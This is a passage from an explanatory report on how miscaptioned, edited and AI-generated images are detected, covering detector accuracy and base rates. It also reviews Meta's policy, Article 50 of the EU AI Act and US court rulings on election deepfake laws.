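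The cost of the phone call is also likely to fall. If software could hold the conversation for £1 a call, the break-even payoff would drop from £12,475 to £225, and cloning the voices of ordinary people's relatives could become profitable on a large scale. The $5 million in distress losses reported to the FBI suggests this had not happened in the United States by 2025, unless most victims never reported their losses.

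## How each kind is detected and what the rules cover

A call to head office can expose a fraud like the one at Arup however the criminals made their fakes, but most technical checks work only on certain kinds of fake. Some find the original material, some find traces of tampering, and others look for signs of AI, so one check may easily miss a fake that another catches.

### Finding the original or the place

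A reverse image search reduces a picture to a list of numbers and looks for similar lists from pictures it has already indexed. It can often find a match even if someone has cropped or recompressed the picture. To search for a video, people use still frames from it.

A reverse image search can show that footage is older than the event it supposedly shows. Footage of the Ajman market fire was online in August 2020, so it can't show an attack in 2026. The search may also find the unaltered version of an edited photograph, but for a scene generated from text, it can at best find other copies of the fake. Finding no match isn't evidence of AI, because a genuine photograph taken this morning has no earlier copies.

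Geolocation means working out where a camera stood by comparing roads, buildings or coastlines with maps and satellite pictures. It exposes miscaptioned media when the caption names the wrong place, and it can also expose a generated scene presented as a real place. Chrysidis and colleagues reproduce a Community Note that used satellite imagery to show that the building in an AI-generated picture didn't match the stated location. Geolocation is little help with close-ups, pictures of open sea, or fakes made from a real photograph of the right place.

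### Traces, watermarks and signed records

Forensic software checks for parts of a file that don't belong together. A camera's sensor leaves fine noise across the picture, so a patch from another photograph may have noise that doesn't match, or signs of having been compressed more times than its surroundings. The repeated frames in the Pelosi video are a similar trace. Gazis and colleagues explain that blending, noise removal and re-encoding hide the obvious traces of a deepfake but may leave subtler ones. Social media platforms also recompress most uploads, which further weakens the evidence.

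These traces show that someone changed a file, but not that the change was misleading. Brightening a picture also leaves traces, and a photograph with the wrong caption may have none.

An invisible watermark, such as the one Google adds to Gemini's pictures, is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a matching detector can recognise. Finding it is strong evidence that the tool made or edited the picture, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the picture was made without AI, because a faker may have used another tool or damaged the watermark.

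A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how the file was captured and edited. The camera or editing program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file was changed and not signed again. Unlike an AI watermark, a provenance record can help with miscaptioned media, since a signed date in 2020 would contradict a caption that dates the footage to 2026. However, most old footage has no such record, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a fake.

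| Check | Miscaptioned media | Hand-edited media | AI edit of a real photograph | Scene generated from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse search | Yes, if an earlier copy is online | Yes, if the original is online | Yes, if the original is online | No original to find |
| Geolocation | If the caption names the wrong place | Rarely | Rarely | If it claims to show a real place |
| Forensic traces | No | Often, in a good copy | Sometimes | Sometimes |
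| AI detector | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| AI watermark | No | No | If the tool adds one | If the tool adds one |
| Provenance record | If it contradicts the caption | If it lists the edit | If it lists the edit | If the tool adds one |

Even a perfect AI detector would pass the Forrestal photograph, because a camera took it. Of 1,000 misleading images with the same share of AI images as CONVEX, the Community Notes dataset, the detector would flag about 160. Anyone who took "not AI" to mean "true" would believe the other 840 or so.

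### How well AI detectors work

Real detectors are far from perfect. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images, which served as the genuine photographs. Three of the systems were specialised detectors. The other three were general AI models that can interpret pictures, and the researchers asked them whether each image was AI or real. The table shows the four systems for which they give figures at both the start and end of the period.

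| System | Type | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Real images wrongly flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree | Specialised | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

RINE's overall accuracy fell from 74% to 54% by late 2025, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With equal numbers of real and AI images, that accuracy implies RINE was flagging about 31% of the real photographs as well as 39% of the AI images. A positive result was therefore very weak evidence that an image was AI-generated. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate system over the whole period, at 70%. It caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones.

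The researchers used the detectors as published, without retraining them on newer images, so part of the decline reflects how quickly detectors go out of date. Retraining would probably recover some of the loss until the next generation of image models arrived. The labels were also imperfect, so even a flawless detector might have scored only about 92%. Gemma 3 had an unfair advantage because it had helped to label the images, although it could read the notes while labelling.

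Specialised detectors and general models sometimes missed different fakes. All three specialised detectors missed a clean-looking image of a pope with a rainbow flag, while the general models caught it, possibly because the scene was implausible. The specialised detectors caught a picture that supposedly showed Joe Biden in an ordinary scene, but the general models missed it. Using both types together might therefore catch more fakes.

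The general models in this test were small or fairly old by late 2026, but newer chatbots also struggle. California's AI Transparency Act now requires companies to provide provenance data for the images they generate and free public tools for detecting synthetic media. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center repeated its tests after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. Chatbots may not have access to the new detection tools, so this result doesn't show that the tools fail. But a user who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may not know that a better tool exists.

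### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a much better detector can produce many false alarms when most of the images it checks aren't AI-generated. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 images are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would correctly flag 135 images and wrongly flag 85, so about 39% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | AI-generated | Not AI-generated | Total |
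|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as AI | 135 | 85 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 765 | 780 |

Only 135 of the 220 flagged images, or about 61%, are AI-generated. If AI images made up 1% of the total, as they might in an ordinary collection of photographs, that share would fall to about 8%. If they made up 15% and the detector had GPT-5-mini's error rates, it would be about 39%.

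A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Running another 90% detector on the 220 flagged images would leave about 122 AI images and 9 false alarms, so 93% of the remaining flags would be right. But two detectors trained on similar pictures often make the same mistakes. Searching for an original is a more independent second check, and it can also expose a false caption.

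A politician can use a false alarm to dismiss a genuine recording. A flag is a reasonable basis for looking more closely at a picture, but a weak one for telling the public it is fake.

### When note-writers agree

People who write and rate Community Notes can use any of these checks. In CONVEX, raters agreed on 36.2% of posts with AI-generated videos and 29.5% of posts with miscaptioned ones. Reaching agreement took an average of 1.26 notes for AI-generated videos and 1.41 for miscaptioned ones. For images, the agreement rates were much closer, at 30.5% for AI-generated and 28.4% for miscaptioned.

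Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI videos still had visible flaws that settled the matter once someone pointed them out. Another possible reason is that "this is AI" is a simpler claim than explaining where old footage came from, and less likely to start a political argument.

Some notes also link to a chatbot's opinion, often Grok's, as evidence. A shared source may help raters agree, but the detection results suggest they could agree on a wrong answer. The verdicts are evidence of how persuasive the notes were, but only indirect evidence of how accurate they were.

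A correct note may also come too late. Chrysidis and colleagues cite internal tests from the pilot, in which people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post. But research after the full launch found no significant fall in engagement overall, probably because much of the sharing happened before the notes appeared.

### Software for false captions

Researchers have also tried to detect miscaptioned photographs automatically. The main task in the cheapfake-detection challenge that Aneja and colleagues organised in 2022 was to compare one image with two captions. The software should return "out of context" if both captions concern the same thing in the picture but describe different events, but not if they merely differ in wording. For example, two captions for a zoo photograph fit the same event, although one named a woman at a giraffe's birthday celebration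 and the other said that the giraffe had turned one.

The challenge used COSMOS, a collection of about 200,000 images and 450,000 captions, with a public test of 1,000 images. The organisers scored speed and model size as well as accuracy, since a platform might need to check posts in real time on modest hardware. The method published with COSMOS in 2021 was about 85% accurate. Language models have since become much better at comparing sentences, so current software could probably be much more accurate.

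But finding a conflict doesn't show which caption is false. If one post places the Ajman fire in Dubai and another in Tel Aviv, the software should flag the conflict, although both are wrong. The software also needs a second caption, which usually means first finding another copy of the picture through a reverse image search. The method could help fact-checkers choose which pictures to examine, as Aneja and colleagues recommend.

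In a second task, the software had only one caption and had to judge whether it was genuine. This task is much harder and closer to what a social media user faces. The public test had only 100 images, so a score of 65% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### The Biden clip and Meta's policy

A rule that applies only to AI will miss most cheapfakes, which is the same problem detectors have. Meta's old policy did not cover the looped Biden clip, partly because the clip was made without AI. The policy also covered only invented speech, so it would not have covered a deepfake of the same gesture. The Oversight Board criticized the policy in its 2024 ruling but let the clip stay up.

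Meta has since relied more on labels. Čejková (2026), in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, compared versions of Meta's published rules and found that in July 2024 Meta moved its section on manipulated media from content it removes to content it labels. By June 2026, the misinformation page mentioned AI only where it required users to disclose photorealistic images or video and realistic audio. Čejková objects that labels leave checking to users, whose attention and media literacy vary.

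Her main example shows why a rule based on harm can be more useful. A video on Facebook in Czechia showed an AI-generated newsreader announcing that a well-known cardiologist had died after someone pushed him under a metro train. The supposed footage of his death came from an unrelated incident in New York. An AI-generated version of the doctor then promoted a miracle cure for blood vessels. The video was partly a deepfake and partly miscaptioned media. Meta removed it after a fact-checking project flagged it, and Čejková thinks Meta probably did so under its ban on promoting miracle cures, which applies whether or not a post uses AI. The profile that posted the video was later active again.

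### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate transparency duties for companies that supply generative AI and people who use it professionally. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

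Suppliers must mark synthetic pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this rule, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Professional users must also label deepfakes as artificial in a way people can see or hear. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

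The Act's definition of a deepfake includes objects, places and events as well as people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that the subject need only be plausible. The picture of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire would therefore count as a deepfake if someone made it today. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

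The Act's exemption for personal use also applies to the labelling duty, even when people post deepfakes on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional, so people who run pages of AI fakes for advertising income should label them. A platform that only hosts the picture has no labelling duty under Article 50. Suppliers of open-source systems must add the marks, but those who release only a model or another component don't have to, so fakers who run the software themselves can produce unmarked images.

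The Act exempts AI tools from marking when they only assist with standard editing. The guidelines' examples include sharpening and noise removal, but not changes that alter a picture's meaning. Sharpening the Pretti frame could have been exempt if the model had not made a phone look like a gun. A company can't easily predict which requests will cause such an error, so it may be simplest to mark every picture.

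None of these duties applies to the Forrestal photograph or the slowed-down Pelosi video. The EU's Digital Services Act covers more. Its list of steps that very large platforms can take against serious risks includes prominently marking generated or manipulated media that falsely appears authentic. The Commission confirms that this applies to fakes made with any tool, which would include the Pelosi video. But the wording seems to leave out the most common kind of fake, an old photograph with a new caption, because the photograph is neither generated nor manipulated. The platforms' general duty to reduce risks from disinformation could still cover it.

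Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the new rules can improve accountability but can't deal with the wider threats to European democracies by themselves. The rules have applied for only four months, and the marking requirement for older systems for only three days, so it is too early to measure their effect.

### Election deepfakes in American courts

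American states that tried to restrict election deepfakes have mostly lost in court, because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much that is false.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal district court in California permanently blocked the state's AB 2839. One of the challengers, Christopher Kohls, had made the mock Kamala Harris advertisement that Musk reposted. The law covered deceptive election media that was "digitally created or modified", so it applied to ordinary editing as well as AI, but not to false captions.

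Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that the law was vague and restricted more speech than necessary. The law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, and treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. California compared it to defamation and fraud laws, but the judge answered that it punished speech that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whereas fraud requires someone to have relied on the falsehood or suffered an actual injury.

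Earlier that month Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

Hawaii's law made it an offence to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional in January (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026), finding that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Calvert, in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law. In September a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new law on AI election deepfakes (Hansen, *Federal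 judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes remains in effect while it is challenged in court. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend it because of the challenger's delay, not because of the law's content. The state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for the suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X has challenged the law separately, and the state wants the judge to dismiss that case because X hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court temporarily blocked the state's separate ban on nudification tools in October.

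California's law failed even though it wasn't limited to AI, so covering every digital tool doesn't solve the free-speech problem. A narrower law on proven fraud or defamation would be easier to defend, but it would usually punish the faker only after the election.

### Whether rules should depend on AI

The best argument for AI-specific rules is that a few companies make most of the popular generative tools, and a government can require them to mark pictures before anyone sees them. False captions have no equivalent supplier to regulate. Officials would also only have to decide whether a model made a picture, which is a narrower question than whether the picture is misleading and doesn't require them to judge political truth. Disclosure is most valuable when the whole scene is generated, because there is no original for viewers to find.

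An AI label applies to harmless pictures as well as harmful ones, and it doesn't show whether the accompanying claim is true. If people come to expect a label on every AI image, they may trust unlabelled pictures more, including miscaptioned ones. The think tank interface's *Position Statement* points out that the AI Act regulates AI systems and their use, while other laws determine whether content is illegal.

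Rules based on deception or harm can cover both kinds of fake. In England and Wales, for example, the laws on sexual images apply to a face pasted by hand as well as to an AI-generated nude. In the New Hampshire robocall case, the Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer for disguising the number the calls came from, so it could have imposed the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Such rules are harder to apply to political claims, where people disagree about what is misleading and a mistake could suppress legitimate criticism.

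The two approaches are compatible if they apply to different people. Toolmakers can mark their models' output without judging whether it is true, while laws on fraud, threats and sexual abuse can punish people for what they do with a fake. Neither approach does much when someone shares an old photograph with a false caption by mistake. In that case, a link to the original is usually more useful than a penalty.
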